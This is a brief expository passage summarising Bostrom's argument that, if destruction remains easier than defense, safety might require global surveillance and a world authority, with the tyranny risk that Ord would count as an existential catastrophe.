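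Bostrom considers the possibility that destruction is easier than defense even at technological maturity. Safety would then depend on stopping everyone who might use the dangerous technology, for as long as it existed. He suggests that this could require constant surveillance of every person and a global authority able to overrule any country. He accepts that such a system might help a tyrant stay in power, and Ord counts a dystopia that humanity could never recover from as an existential catastrophe.
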